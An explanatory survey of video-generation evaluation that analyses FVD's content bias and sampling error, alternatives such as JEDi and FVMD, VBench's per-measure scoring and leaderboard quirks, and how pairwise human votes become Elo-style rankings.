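| Features | Corruption | Share on appearance | Share on flicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| VideoMAE | Motion blur | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| I3D | Warping | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| VideoMAE | Warping | 0.28 | 0.55 |

With I3D, the flickering videos differ from real ones mostly in the directions that the frame damage already affects, while with VideoMAE further trained on Something-Something, they differ mostly in the flicker directions. For blur, the contrast is even sharper when using only the top direction of each kind. The values for I3D are 0.33 on appearance and 0.02 on flicker, compared with 0.06 and 0.47 for VideoMAE.

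The shares for I3D and warping add up to more than 1 because Lee and Kim found the two groups of directions separately, so the groups needn't be perpendicular. If two directions are 45 degrees apart, an arrow pointing along one has a share of 1 on that direction and 0.5 on the other, so the shares count part of the distance twice.

To check whether this overlap affects the result, Lee and Kim assigned the shared part to each group in turn and measured what the other group added. For blur with I3D, flicker added 0.08 to appearance, while appearance added 0.47 to flicker. With VideoMAE, flicker still contributed more either way. For warping with I3D, whichever group received the shared part contributed more, so the evidence of bias is weaker. That fits the flicker test, in which FVD responded much more strongly to warping than to blur.

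Because corrupted real videos are only a stand-in for generated ones, Lee and Kim used ModelScope, a text-to-video model, to generate 2,048 clips from the names of the UCF-101 actions. When they used the blur directions with I3D, appearance accounted for 0.29 of the distance from real videos and flicker for 0.15. With VideoMAE, the fractions were 0.095 and 0.096.

The flicker share was therefore about half the appearance share with I3D and equal to it with VideoMAE. Lee and Kim describe this as a shift towards flicker, although both shares were smaller with VideoMAE and the balance changed because the appearance share fell further. With the warping directions, the appearance share was larger for both networks. Together, the two groups covered only 18% to 38% of the distance, depending on the network and the corruption, so most of the difference between ModelScope's videos and the real ones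 lay in directions that neither group represents.

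## Can a better distribution distance replace FVD?

Some of FVD's faults come from the details of its calculation, and a different formula, feature network or procedure can repair them. For example, a suitable form of VideoMAE reduces content bias. FVD also assumes that features are normally distributed, needs thousands of clips and is sensitive to small differences in video preprocessing. Its other faults come from comparing one collection of videos with another, so every distribution distance shares them.

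### The bell-curve assumption

FVD compares only the means and covariances of video features, so it is zero for any two collections that match on both, however much they differ otherwise. Suppose a feature measures which way a dog runs, with -1 for left and +1 for right, and real dogs go each way half the time. The feature then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator whose values follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gets a distance of zero. But 38% of its values lie between -0.5 and 0.5, where no real clip falls, so many of its dogs are running more or less towards the camera.

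In *Beyond FVD*, Luo, Favero and colleagues (2025) tested whether I3D features follow a many-dimensional bell curve, as FVD assumes. They extracted features from 48,501 clips in 11 datasets and applied three standard statistical tests. All three rejected the bell curve on every dataset, and features from other networks gave similar results. With thousands of clips, such tests can detect even a small departure from a bell curve, so these results don't show how much the assumption distorts a typical FVD score.

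### Why FVD needs thousands of clips

A covariance matrix for 400 features has 80,200 different entries to estimate from the clips, because each feature has a variance and each pair of features has a covariance. With only 100 clips, the estimated matrix has variation in at most 99 of the 400 directions in feature space.

These errors push FVD upwards. A perfect generator's true distance from real video is zero, but two random samples never have exactly the same mean and covariance, so the measured distance is always above zero. If the 400 features are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, the expected FVD between $n$ real clips and $n$ clips from a perfect generator is roughly $81{,}000/n$. That is 81 with 1,000 clips, 40 with 2,000 and 16 with 5,000. Nearly all of this error comes from estimating the covariance matrix. I3D's features are correlated and have unequal variances,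 so the actual figures differ, but doubling the number of clips still only halves the error.

Luo and colleagues measured the distance between the training and test videos of the same dataset using more and more clips. They counted a score as settled once it stayed within 5% of its value at 5,000 clips. By this test, FVD settled at 4,350 clips on UCF-101 and 4,700 on Something-Something. But FVD may not have settled even at 5,000 clips, because a score that consisted entirely of sampling error and shrank in inverse proportion to the number of clips would pass the test at about 4,760 clips while still falling.

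Many evaluations use far fewer videos. *Phased One-Step Adversarial Equilibrium for Video Diffusion Models* (2025) computes FVD from 100 clips for each of two face datasets. *Ctrl-Crash* (2025), on generating videos of car crashes, compares 200 generated videos with their 200 matching recordings, but compares 2,000 videos from a rival system with 500 randomly chosen recordings. The two comparisons differ in sampling error and in how similar the content is, since only the first uses matching scenes. *ShadowDancer* (2026), which introduces a video model controlled by actions, omits FVD for its robot videos because there are too few for a stable estimate.

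Some researchers get more samples from a small dataset by cutting each video into short, overlapping clips. Luo and colleagues object that this biases the score, because clips from the same video share much of their content.

Generating more videos reduces the sampling error but doesn't bring FVD into line with viewers' preferences. *MAD* (2026), which adapts a general video generator to driving, computes FVD from 5,000 videos per model. For the larger of two model sizes, the original generator scored best at 56.15, followed by the MAD version at 59.61 and a conventionally fine-tuned version at 69.56. The fine-tuned version had the best FID. The researchers concluded that neither score strictly follows human preference for driving videos. They had an interest in that conclusion, since their own model didn't come first on either score.

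### Resizing and compression

An evaluator has to resize most videos for I3D, and resizing methods differ in how much they smooth fine detail. Compression also removes detail, so if the real videos are compressed and the generated ones come straight from the model, part of the distance may be due to compression.

Brooks and colleagues cite the StyleGAN-V study, which found that even image compression settings change FVD, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. They therefore used one procedure for all their own comparisons, with 2,048 clips from each collection. They found FVD most useful for comparing slightly different versions of the same model.

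A new distance wouldn't remove this problem, because other feature networks may also respond to compression and resizing. The remedy is to process both collections in the same way and publish the code, along with the choice of features. *Taming Video Models for 3D and 4D Generation via Zero-Shot Camera Control* (2025) uses the 1,024-feature version of FVD, which has 524,800 covariance entries to estimate, compared with 80,200 for the 400-feature version.

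### How JEDi works

Luo and colleagues designed JEDi (JEPA embedding distance) to replace both FVD's features and its formula. The features come from V-JEPA, a self-supervised video network trained to predict the features of hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels. JEDi uses a version with an extra layer trained to recognise the hand movements in the Something-Something dataset. This version describes each clip with 1,280 numbers.

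The formula is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a kernel, which is a function $k$ that measures how similar two clips are. For generated clips $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and real clips $y_1,\dots,y_n$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity between two generated clips, and the second is the average similarity between two real ones. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between a generated clip and a real one. If both collections come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal apart from sampling error, and the result is close to zero. The formula never compares a clip with itself, so it avoids the upward bias that FVD has with small samples.

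JEDi's kernel is a polynomial of degree 2:

$$k(x,y)=(x\cdot y)^2$$

Here $x\cdot y$ means multiplying the two lists of features entry by entry and adding up the results.

Luo and colleagues say that MMD removes the need to assume a bell curve. That is true of the formula, but this kernel still can't detect the difference in the example of the running dogs. With a single feature, the distance simplifies to

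$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\big(\mathbb{E}[x^2]-\mathbb{E}[y^2]\big)^2$$

The average square is 1 both for the dogs that run left or right and for the bell curve, so JEDi's formula also gives zero. It even gives zero if every generated dog runs right, because 1 squared is 1, while the Fréchet distance would be 2. With many features, JEDi compares the average product of every pair of features, so it would be much less likely to miss a collection of identical clips. But it uses only averages of squares and products, and unlike FVD it doesn't compare the means separately.

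Other kernels can detect more differences. Adding 1 to $x\cdot y$ before squaring would make the distance compare means as well, and a polynomial of degree 4 would also separate the two groups of dogs, whose average fourth powers are 1 and 3. Luo and colleagues chose the degree-2 kernel partly because it needed the fewest clips with V-JEPA's features, but it may need fewer clips partly because it compares less.

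### The evidence for JEDi

JEDi settled after 700 clips on UCF-101 and 800 on Something-Something, about a sixth of what FVD needed by the same 5% rule.

Luo and colleagues also tested how the two scores respond to blur. They compared a dataset's training videos with its test videos, then blurred the test videos by an amount that varied randomly from frame to frame.

| Blur added | FVD | JEDi |
|---|---|---|
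| None | 69.0 | 0.017 |
| Low | 68.1 | 0.038 |
| Medium | 97.4 | 0.256 |
| High | 177.3 | 0.571 |

The lightest blur lowered FVD by about 1%, as if the videos had improved, while JEDi more than doubled. This drop in FVD was larger than its variation over ten repeats. Both scores rose steadily with heavier blur.

Luo and colleagues also tested the metrics on a video generator as it learned to produce driving scenes. They saw its videos improve at each saved stage of training, and its JEDi score fell every time. The rank correlation between training time and score was -1 for JEDi, -0.9 for MMD with VideoMAE's features, and -0.6 for FVD. These values fit a test with five stages, where -0.9 means that one neighbouring pair was ranked in the wrong order. JEDi's advantage over the VideoMAE version could therefore come from a single pair.

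For their human study, Luo and colleagues' 2024 preprint describes using 24 videos from each of two datasets, one of human actions and one of skies. The researchers corrupted the videos with two levels of blur, warping, or random black and white dots. Twenty people judged each comparison between two kinds of damage. The researchers combined the answers into a severity score for each kind and measured how closely each metric's scores matched these severity scores. On average, JEDi matched people's judgments 34% better than FVD did.

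Each comparison between a metric and the raters uses only four kinds of artificial damage, none of which came from a generator. The raters' agreement was also lower for skies (54%) than for human actions (84%). According to the preprint, another distance using V-JEPA features matched human judgment slightly better than JEDi, but the researchers preferred JEDi because it needs fewer clips. They found that the choice of features affected the results more than the choice of distance.

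Luo and colleagues tested generated videos from three text-to-video models that human raters had ranked last, in the middle and first out of ten. They used real videos with matching descriptions as the reference set.

| Model | Human ranking | FVD | JEDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune-A-Video | Worst | 884.1 | 4.427 |
| Show-1 | Middle | 445.6 | 2.164 |
| LaVie | Best | 279.9 | 0.722 |

JEDi and FVD both ranked the models in the same order as the raters. JEDi needed 100 to 300 videos to reach a stable score, while FVD needed 600 to 900. But the models were so widely separated that the test can't show which metric is better at ranking close competitors.

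In an independent test, FVD and JEDi agreed equally well with human judgments of video quality. *What Are You Doing?* (Bugliarello, Arnab and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,544 real videos of people and used it to evaluate models that animate a person from a photograph and a sequence of poses. Both metrics had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the human judgments, compared with 0.22 for FID. The researchers kept FVD because it was faster. The test may have favoured FVD, since some of the videos came from Kinetics, the source of I3D's training data, and all of them show human actions.

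*WorldArena* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate what a robot will see, includes a score that uses V-JEPA features and the same kernel as JEDi. The evidence for JEDi is clearest when there are too few videos for FVD, and weaker on whether it ranks current generators more accurately than FVD.

### Measuring motion from tracked points

Another way to replace I3D is to measure movement directly. *Fréchet Video Motion Distance* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) introduced FVMD, which ignores appearance and compares how points move. A tracking network follows 400 points, arranged in a grid on the first frame, through 16 frames of video. The change in a point's position from one frame to the next is its velocity, and the change in its velocity is its acceleration. A dog that jerks backwards for one frame produces sudden accelerations that are rare in real footage.

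FVMD then divides the clip into 64 blocks, each covering 25 points over four frames. Within each block, it sorts the velocities into eight directions and adds up their sizes on a logarithmic scale, then does the same for the accelerations. This gives 1,024 numbers per clip. The final step is the same as in FVD, so FVMD keeps the bell-curve assumption. Its covariance matrix has over six times as many entries as FVD's.

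Liu and colleagues tested FVMD on more than 300 versions of three models that generate dance videos. Over 200 people compared videos from selected versions. Among versions with nearly equal FVD, FVMD had an average correlation of 0.92 with human scores. When the versions had clearly different scores on the metric under test, the average correlation was 0.68 for FVMD and 0.10 for FVD. Each figure averages three correlations, each computed from only four versions, so these numbers are imprecise. All the videos showed TikTok dances, where movement is most of what there is to judge.

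A dog whose coat changes colour could still score well on FVMD if its legs move correctly. FVMD scores also aren't always comparable between papers. *Forecasting Motion in the Wild* (2026), for example, computes FVMD with 2,048 blocks instead of the original 64.

Allen and colleagues also compute a Fréchet distance from tracked points, but they take the features from their path-reconstruction network instead of counting directions.

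### What every distribution distance misses

A distance between collections of videos doesn't identify which videos are bad. If one dog in 2,000 has five legs, the averages barely change. Even a common fault can have little effect on the distance if it affects only a small part of the picture. Bugliarello and colleagues found that objects sometimes vanished while people were handling them, yet judged by FVD, the models handled such scenes well. The distance also stays the same if a generator gives every user a video that someone else asked for.

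If the reference set is the training data, a generator that replays its training videos gets a perfect FVD of zero. Real videos that the generator has never seen score worse, such as the test videos in the blur experiment, which scored 69.0. Using unseen videos as the reference set removes the advantage of copying but doesn't reveal it. Replayed training videos would score about as well as new videos from a perfect generator, because both come from the same distribution. Detecting copies requires searching the training data for the closest match to each generated video.

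### Which real videos should count?

A reference set can also leave out the events that matter most. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examines models that predict what a car's camera will see next. Most driving datasets contain almost no crashes, so a model trained on them may learn that dangerous situations always end safely. The researchers trained a new model on ordinary driving and real accidents, and compared it with the earlier models Vista and GEM.

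On ordinary driving, the new model's FID, FVD and JEDi scores were similar to or better than those of Vista and GEM. The researchers then gave each model a frame from half a second before each of 100 real collisions, watched the generated videos and recorded whether a collision occurred. The new model predicted a collision in 86% of cases, Vista in 9% and GEM in 12%. In Vista's and GEM's videos, the other vehicle sometimes vanished or the car left its specified path. The scores for ordinary driving couldn't reveal this difference, because the reference videos contained no crashes. Those scores were also based on only 50 clips from one dataset and 100 from another.

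Lee and Kim found that the choice of reference set can determine whether a change counts as an improvement. Extra refinement steps raised Stable Diffusion's ImageReward scores but worsened its FID on COCO, mainly because the generated scenes became simpler. COCO photographs tend to be cluttered, so a picture of one dog on an empty beach moves the generated images further from them as a set, even if people would like it better.

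Extra steps also brought the pictures slightly closer to COCO along many minor directions, but the shift towards simplicity outweighed this. With some other reference sets, more steps lowered FID. A developer who removes steps to speed up a generator could therefore see FID on COCO improve while the pictures get worse. This evidence concerns images, and ImageReward only predicts human preferences. But FVD uses the same formula as FID and also depends on a reference set.

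Choosing reference videos is hardest when nobody has filmed what the prompt describes. For "a dog running on a beach on Mars", an evaluator could combine ordinary dog videos with pictures from Mars rovers, but no clip would show how a dog runs in a third of Earth's gravity. A generator that got the gait right might then score worse than one that copied how dogs run on Earth. Using scenes from animated films as the reference would measure how closely the output resembles an animator's style, and using another generator's videos would reward imitating that generator's mistakes. A broad collection of real footage could still show whether a model usually produces realistic textures and movement, but a good score wouldn't establish that the model correctly shows how a dog would run on Mars.

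### Detecting lost variety

The best argument for keeping distribution distances is that judging videos one at a time can't reveal lost variety. Generating several videos from the same prompt can reveal some of it without real footage, but a reference set helps show how much variety to expect and can show that a generator leaves out whole kinds of video.

Lee and Kim discuss a case from protein design, where researchers often check generated structures one at a time by testing whether a suitable protein would fold into each. A generator can do well on this test by producing mostly helices, which fold easily, and few beta sheets, another common structure. Other researchers introduced Protein FID, a Fréchet distance for protein structures, to detect this imbalance. Lee and Kim generated 467 structures with one model and found that 58% contained no beta sheets.

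The Protein FID score was high mostly because the generated structures were too regular, which accounted for about two-thirds of the distance. The contrast between helices and sheets accounted for only 5.5%. The generated structures also lacked variety along the second and third most important directions, where they had only 5% and 16% of the variance of real proteins. Together, these two directions contributed 18% of the distance. The total score responds to lost variety, but it doesn't show how much of the distance comes from missing variety and how much from other differences.

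## What can be scored from the video and its prompt alone?

An evaluator can score each quality of a video separately, without a reference set, using a tool chosen for that quality. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) argues that a single number such as FVD doesn't show what a model does well and badly. It adds that some users care most about flicker and others about whether the video follows the prompt.

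VBench splits quality into 16 measures, of which seven assess the video alone and nine compare it with the prompt. Each measure has about 100 prompts chosen to test it, though some measures share a list. The prompts for subject consistency all describe an animal or vehicle in motion, because a running dog is more likely to change shape than a sitting one. The suite is strictly reference-free. The survey *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025) describes it as a possible standard for the field, and *VBench++* (2024) extends it to videos that start from an image.

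### From frames to scores

Subject consistency tests whether the dog stays the same dog. DINO, a self-supervised image network, turns each frame $t$ into a list of features $d_t$, scaled to length one. The supplement to *VBench* (2024) gives the score for a video of $T$ frames as

$$S_{\text{subject}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{d_1\cdot d_t+d_{t-1}\cdot d_t}{2}$$

Each product is 1 when two frames have identical features. Comparing each frame with the previous one detects sudden changes, and comparing it with the first detects slow ones. If a labrador gradually turns into a terrier, the average similarity might be 0.99 between neighbouring frames but 0.60 with the first frame, which gives a score of 0.795. Huang and colleagues chose DINO because its training doesn't teach it to ignore differences between two animals of the same kind. But the features describe the whole frame, so a dog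 that turns round or runs towards the camera can also lower the score. Background consistency uses the same formula with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text.

Flicker is the average change in pixel values from one frame $f_t$ to the next, turned round so that a higher score is better:

$$S_{\text{flicker}}=1-\frac{1}{255\,(T-1)}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{MAE}(f_t,f_{t+1})$$

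MAE is the mean absolute difference over all pixels. If a video alternates between 5 brightness levels too high and 5 too low, neighbouring frames differ by 10 levels and the score is 96.1%. A video that is steadily 5 levels too bright scores 100%, whereas PSNR can't distinguish the two. Motion, such as a running dog, also changes the pixels, so VBench measures flicker only on still scenes. Its prompts ask for a static scene, and a program that estimates optical flow removes videos that move anyway.

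For motion smoothness, the evaluator deletes every second frame and has an interpolation network rebuild the missing ones from their neighbours. The score is 1 minus the mean absolute difference between the rebuilt and deleted frames, with that difference again divided by 255. Interpolation networks usually treat movement over a few frames as a straight line or a simple curve, so a dog that jerks backwards for one frame will be hard to rebuild. *VBench* also presents this as a check on physical laws, but it is a weak one because impossible motion can be smooth, as when a dog glides an inch above the sand, and real motion can be abrupt, as when a ball bounces.

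VBench measures the amount of motion, which it calls dynamic degree, using RAFT, a network that estimates optical flow. It averages the largest 5% of movements in a video, so that a small moving object counts, and classes the video as moving or still. A model's score is the share of its videos classed as moving. A video of a dog swaying or running backwards can therefore count as much as one of a dog sprinting normally. *Kepler4D*, which reports VBench scores beside PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, warns that dynamic degree measures activity rather than accuracy.

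VBench uses two trained predictors to score individual frames. One rates each frame's beauty from 0 to 10, based on layout, colour and artistic quality. The other, MUSIQ, was trained on ratings of smartphone photographs and scores each frame for blur, noise and over-exposure. VBench averages each predictor's scores over the whole video, so shuffling the frames doesn't change the result. A sharp, well-lit video of a dog with five legs may also score well on both.

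Prompt adherence has several tools. For an object, a detector searches every frame, and the score is the share of frames in which it finds, say, a dog. For an action, a classifier trained on Kinetics-400 has to recognise it from 16 frames. For the prompt as a whole, ViCLIP, a network trained on 10 million pairs of videos and texts, turns the video into a list $v$ and the prompt into a list $u$, and the score is their cosine similarity:

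$$S_{\text{overall}}=\frac{v\cdot u}{\|v\|\,\|u\|}$$

In one of the supplement's examples, a video that fits "a corgi is playing drum kit" scores 40.1%, and one that lacks the main idea scores 28.9%, so the score should not be read as the percentage of the prompt that a video fulfills.

### The score of a frozen video

Suppose a generator is given the prompt "a dog running on a beach" and returns a video that repeats one sharp picture in every frame. The video scores 100% on subject consistency, background consistency and flicker. Its motion smoothness is also nearly perfect, because a frame is easy to rebuild from two identical neighbours. The models that predict picture quality give it the same scores as they would give the single image. Of the seven measures of video quality, only the amount of motion penalizes the video, with a score of 0.

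Huang and colleagues added that measure because some models produced still videos even when the prompt described movement. *VideoCanvas* notes that one method of inserting a given image partway through a video also often leads to static frames.

How much the penalty matters depends on the weights. The leaderboard first rescales each measure, so that 0 is roughly the worst score a video could get and 100 the best. For subject consistency, the bottom of the scale comes from splicing together frames of unrelated videos. The amount of motion then gets half the weight of each other quality measure:

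$$\text{Quality}=\frac{\text{sum of the six other scores}+0.5\times\text{motion}}{6.5}$$

The table applies this to the scores of Google's Veo 3 on the VBench leaderboard, and to the scores the same videos would get if each were frozen on a typical frame.

| Rescaled measure | Veo 3 | Veo 3, frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 96.9 | 100 |
| Background consistency | 95.8 | 100 |
| Flicker | 98.1 | 100 |
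| Motion smoothness | 98.0 | 100 |
| Amount of motion (half weight) | 72.4 | 0 |
| Aesthetic quality | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| Imaging quality | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Quality score | 85.7 | 81.9 |

Removing all movement from Veo 3's videos would lower its quality score by less than four points. Quality makes up four-fifths of the total score and prompt adherence one-fifth, so if the prompt scores didn't change, the total would fall only from 85.1 to 82.0. In practice, freezing the videos would also lower the scores for human actions and for styles such as "zoom in". Even if both dropped to zero, the total would be 78.2, still higher than 17 entries on the leaderboard.

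Freezing the videos would raise some models' scores. VideoCrafter 0.9 has plenty of movement but poor consistency, and by the same calculation its quality score would rise from 74.9 to 77.2. This would happen without any selection of videos, whereas under FVD, DIGAN's frozen sky videos beat its moving ones only after researchers had selected the best pictures. If the amount of motion were given full weight, freezing would instead lower VideoCrafter's score by 4.3 points and Veo 3's by 8.7.

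The version for animating an image is even more lenient, because it also rewards videos that stay close to the starting picture. The leading entry in May 2026 was DreamX-World 1.0, whose developers gave it a total score of 90.5. A program that only repeated the user's picture would score about 87.2, even with a score of zero for camera movement, provided the picture was as attractive as DreamX-World's frames.

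### How VBench compared its scores with people's choices

For each prompt, Huang and colleagues generated five videos from each of four models and paired them up, which gave 30 comparisons per prompt and about 3,000 per measure. Annotators compared two videos on a single quality and chose the better one or called them equal. When judging subject consistency, for example, they had to ignore flicker and the prompt. The researchers then calculated each model's win rate according to the annotators and according to the automatic score, and correlated the two.

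| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Motion smoothness | 0.998 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.987 |
| Subject consistency | 0.965 |
| Overall match with the prompt | 0.933 |
| Imaging quality | 0.922 |
| Flicker | 0.887 |
| Amount of motion | 0.821 |
| Object class | 0.804 |
| Colour | 0.607 |

Each correlation draws on thousands of judgments but is calculated from only four points, one per model. Huang and colleagues call it Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. With four models and no ties, Spearman's correlation can only be 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on, but the published figures match the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the win rates. For subject consistency, people and the automatic score rank the second and third models in opposite orders, so the rank correlation is 0.8.

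A single model can also produce most of the correlation between automatic scores and human judgments. On temporal style, which includes camera movements, the correlation is 0.975 across all four models but only about 0.2 without CogVideo. CogVideo came last on both measures, winning 0.1% of its comparisons under the automatic score and 35% under human judgment, and that shared last place is enough for a high correlation. The low correlation for colour may be equally uninformative, because people's win rates for the four models all lay between 48% and 51%.

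The annotators also trained by labelling 60 samples, after which the researchers discussed every label they considered wrong and updated the instructions. This makes the labels more consistent, but the correlations then partly measure agreement with the researchers' definitions. All four models date from 2023 or earlier and made clips of two to three seconds, so the test offers little evidence about whether the scores can correctly rank current models of similar quality. It offers no evidence about whether the score for an individual video is right.

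### Scores above those of real video

*VBench* also reports scores for real clips whose captions resemble the prompts. The clips come from WebVid-10M, a large collection of captioned web videos. LaVie was one of the four models in the original study, and the VBench team tested Veo 3 in August 2025. These scores are not rescaled.

| Measure | Real clips | LaVie | Veo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 96.2 | 91.4 | 97.4 |
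| Background consistency | 96.6 | 97.5 | 96.9 |
| Motion smoothness | 98.2 | 96.4 | 99.2 |
| Amount of motion | 44.1 | 49.7 | 72.4 |
| Aesthetic quality | 42.4 | 54.9 | 63.8 |
| Imaging quality | 58.2 | 61.9 | 68.2 |
| Overall match with the prompt | 34.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |

Veo 3 beats the average real clip on everything in the table except the match with the prompt. Video can be more beautiful and sharper than ordinary web footage, so some of this lead may be deserved. But it's unclear what a consistency score higher than that of real footage means. Real dogs look different as they turn and run, so a generator could exceed 96.2 by making its dogs turn less.

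The ViCLIP score for matching the prompt in principle leaves room for improvement, but it hardly separates old models from new ones. VideoCrafter 2.0, tested in April 2024, scored 28.2, slightly above Veo 3. The object tests suggest that prompt adherence has improved and ViCLIP can't detect it, since Veo 3 put all the requested objects in the same frame 82% of the time, compared with 41% for VideoCrafter 2.0.

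*VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the suite's successor, acknowledges that scores on many of the original qualities are approaching saturation. Total scores on the leaderboard are also close together, with the entries from 11th to 26th place within 1.1 points of one another.

### What moves a model up the ranking

Differences of that size can arise without any change to the model. The leaderboard lists the smallest Wan2.1 model twice. It came 14th, with a score of 84.26, on videos its developers generated, and 24th, with 83.31, on videos the VBench team generated. The two entries differed most in the amount of motion, at 86% and 65%.

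Rewriting the prompts has a larger effect. VBench's prompts are often only a few words long, and many developers have a language model expand them before the video model sees them. The VBench team tested Wan2.2 both ways in February 2026. Rewriting raised its total from 82.6 to 84.2, which moved it from 27th to 15th place. Its score rose from 34% to 57% for scenes and from 83% to 96% for human actions, but fell from 68% to 61% for the amount of motion. Both totals are valid, but the higher one measures the language model as well as the video model. Without rewriting, LTX-2, also tested in February 2026, scored 79.4, below the 80.6 of Gen-2 from December 2023. LTX-2 was ahead on video quality but far behind on prompt adherence.

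Open-Sora 2.0 rose from 39th to 11th place between two entries dated 17 days apart in March 2025. Ten of its 16 scores are identical in both. The amount of motion rose from 21% to 71%, subject consistency and smoothness each fell by about a point, and the total rose from 81.7 to 84.3. The amount of motion has only half weight, but it affects the quality score more than any other measure because models differ so much on it. The difference between the models with the least and most motion accounts for 6.5 points of quality, compared with 2.3 points for the full range of subject consistency.

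The ranking also depends on how the suite weights its two halves, video quality and prompt adherence. Prompt adherence accounts for nine of the 16 measures but only a fifth of the total score. With this weighting, OpenAI's Sora (84.3) beats Luma's Dream Machine (83.6). Luma is 4.8 points better at following prompts and 2.0 points worse on video quality, so it would beat Sora if prompt adherence counted for 30% of the total.

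Developers can also optimize for the benchmark itself. The VBench team has published the prompts and scoring code, so anyone can score several settings and submit the best. Huang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning video generators on their human labels. Developers or partners supplied the videos for the top seven entries, while the VBench team generated those for Veo 3, in eighth place. Vidu Q1 is 2.4 points ahead of Veo 3 on the original suite but 4.0 points behind it on VBench-2.0. Tuning to the original suite would produce such a reversal, but VBench-2.0 measures different abilities, so Veo 3 may just be better at those.

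### A diagnosis, and the trouble with adding it up

The separate scores are more useful than the total. Huang and colleagues ran the same tests on frames from the four video models and pictures from image generators, and found that the video models were especially weak at putting several objects together, which FVD could not have shown. The best video model showed all the requested objects 39% of the time, against 70% for the image generator SDXL, and placed them correctly 37% of the time, against 86%. The researchers suggested training on captions that name several objects, adding spatial controls or using a stronger text network.

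The scores vary by subject. CogVideo's aesthetic score was 53% for food and 42% for indoor and everyday scenes. LaVie produced movement for 39% of prompts about people but only 5% of those about architecture, where stillness may be appropriate.

Such a diagnosis depends on the accuracy of its tools. If a detector mistakes a smeared brown shape for a dog, the model gets credit for generating a dog. Adding up the scores also assumes that strength in one quality makes up for weakness in another. A smooth, beautiful video of a cat earns full marks for quality even if the user asked for a dog, though most users would reject it. Consistency, flicker and smoothness also overlap, so four of the 6.5 units of weight in the quality score reward a video for changing little from frame to frame.

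The total combines scores from different videos, because the measures use different prompts. A model can get its flicker score from still scenes and its motion score from running animals, so no single video has to have a lot of motion and be free of flicker.

### VBench-2.0 and harder questions

Zheng and colleagues distinguish videos that look convincing from videos whose content makes sense. Their benchmark, VBench-2.0, tests the latter with 18 measures in five groups: human fidelity, creativity, controllability, physics and common sense. Simple feature similarities can't show whether a story unfolds in the right order, so the benchmark relies heavily on vision-language models, which take in images or video and answer in text.

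For a complicated plot, VBench-2.0 has a vision-language model describe the video and a language model decide whether the description matches the prompt. For simpler matters, the vision-language model answers several yes-or-no questions. If a river should change from blue to brown, the questions are whether it is mostly blue at first, whether it is mostly brown at the end and whether the colour changes. Depending on the measure, VBench-2.0 either averages the answers or gives credit only if all of them are right. A frozen video of a blue river would get one answer out of three right, so it would score one third under the first rule and zero under the second.

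VBench-2.0 uses three detectors to find deformed hands, faces and bodies. They were trained on 150,000 real and generated frames of people, which addresses the concern that tools trained only on real pictures may be inaccurate on generated ones. *VMBench* (2025) similarly fine-tunes a video network on labelled clips for one of its scores. The score combines the network's estimated probabilities for each grade, weighted 0 for "bad", 0.25 for "poor" and so on. VBench-2.0 also measures variety, which the original suite did not, by generating 20 videos from one prompt and comparing their style and content using VGG features.

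The harder tests leave models more room to improve, though not on every measure. In mid-2026 Veo 3 led the VBench-2.0 leaderboard with 66.7. It scored 99.5% for keeping people's clothes the same, but only 40% for showing movements in the requested order and 22% for complex plots, which was the highest plot score of any model listed. It scored 53% for variety, while an older Sora model that ranked ninth overall scored 67%. The total is a plain average of the five groups, so a developer who needs varied footage or a faithful plot still has to check the separate scores.

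## What do human votes on generated videos measure?

VBench's total score depends on weights that its developers chose, such as counting video quality four times as heavily as prompt adherence. Human votes don't need preset weights. Someone watches two videos of a dog running on a beach and picks one based on whatever matters most to them, but the vote doesn't record what that was.

### Rating one video or choosing between two

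The simpler design shows raters one video at a time and asks for a score, often from 1 to 5. The average, called the mean opinion score, measures how good each video is, so averages of 1.3 and 1.6 mean that both videos are poor. But people use such scales differently. Suppose a strict rater would give model A's video a 2 and model B's a 3, while a lenient rater would give them a 4 and a 5. If the lenient rater scores only A and the strict one scores only B, A wins 4 to 3 even though both raters would prefer B.

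In a pairwise vote, one person sees two videos made from the same prompt and picks the better one. This largely cancels out differences in how strict raters are and how difficult prompts are. But the vote doesn't show whether either video is good. For The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026), reporters asked the leading AI platforms for particular dances, and although none of the videos showed the dance requested, a voter could still have picked a winner from any two.

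Counting votes also discards how much better one video is than the other. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, raters marked whether the better video was slightly, clearly or much better. The ranking uses only which video they preferred, so "slightly better" counts as much as "much better".

Zhang, Ma and colleagues surveyed 89 papers on video generation in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (2024) and found that 44 used only automatic scores. Of the rest, nearly 70% had people compare videos, and 17 used rating scales with three or five points. Some laboratories do both. ByteDance's report *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes an internal study with absolute scores and a "Good-Same-Bad" comparison, which lets raters call two videos equal.

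### From votes to a ranking

Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models meet weaker opponents than others. Most leaderboards instead use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a single rating $R$ and assumes that the gap between two ratings determines how often one beats the other:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

A program then finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. The 400-point scale comes from Elo, the rating system used in chess, which is why many leaderboards call their scores Elo scores. A 100-point lead gives an expected win rate of $1/(1 + 10^{-100/400}) \approx 1/1.56$, or about 64%.

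| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

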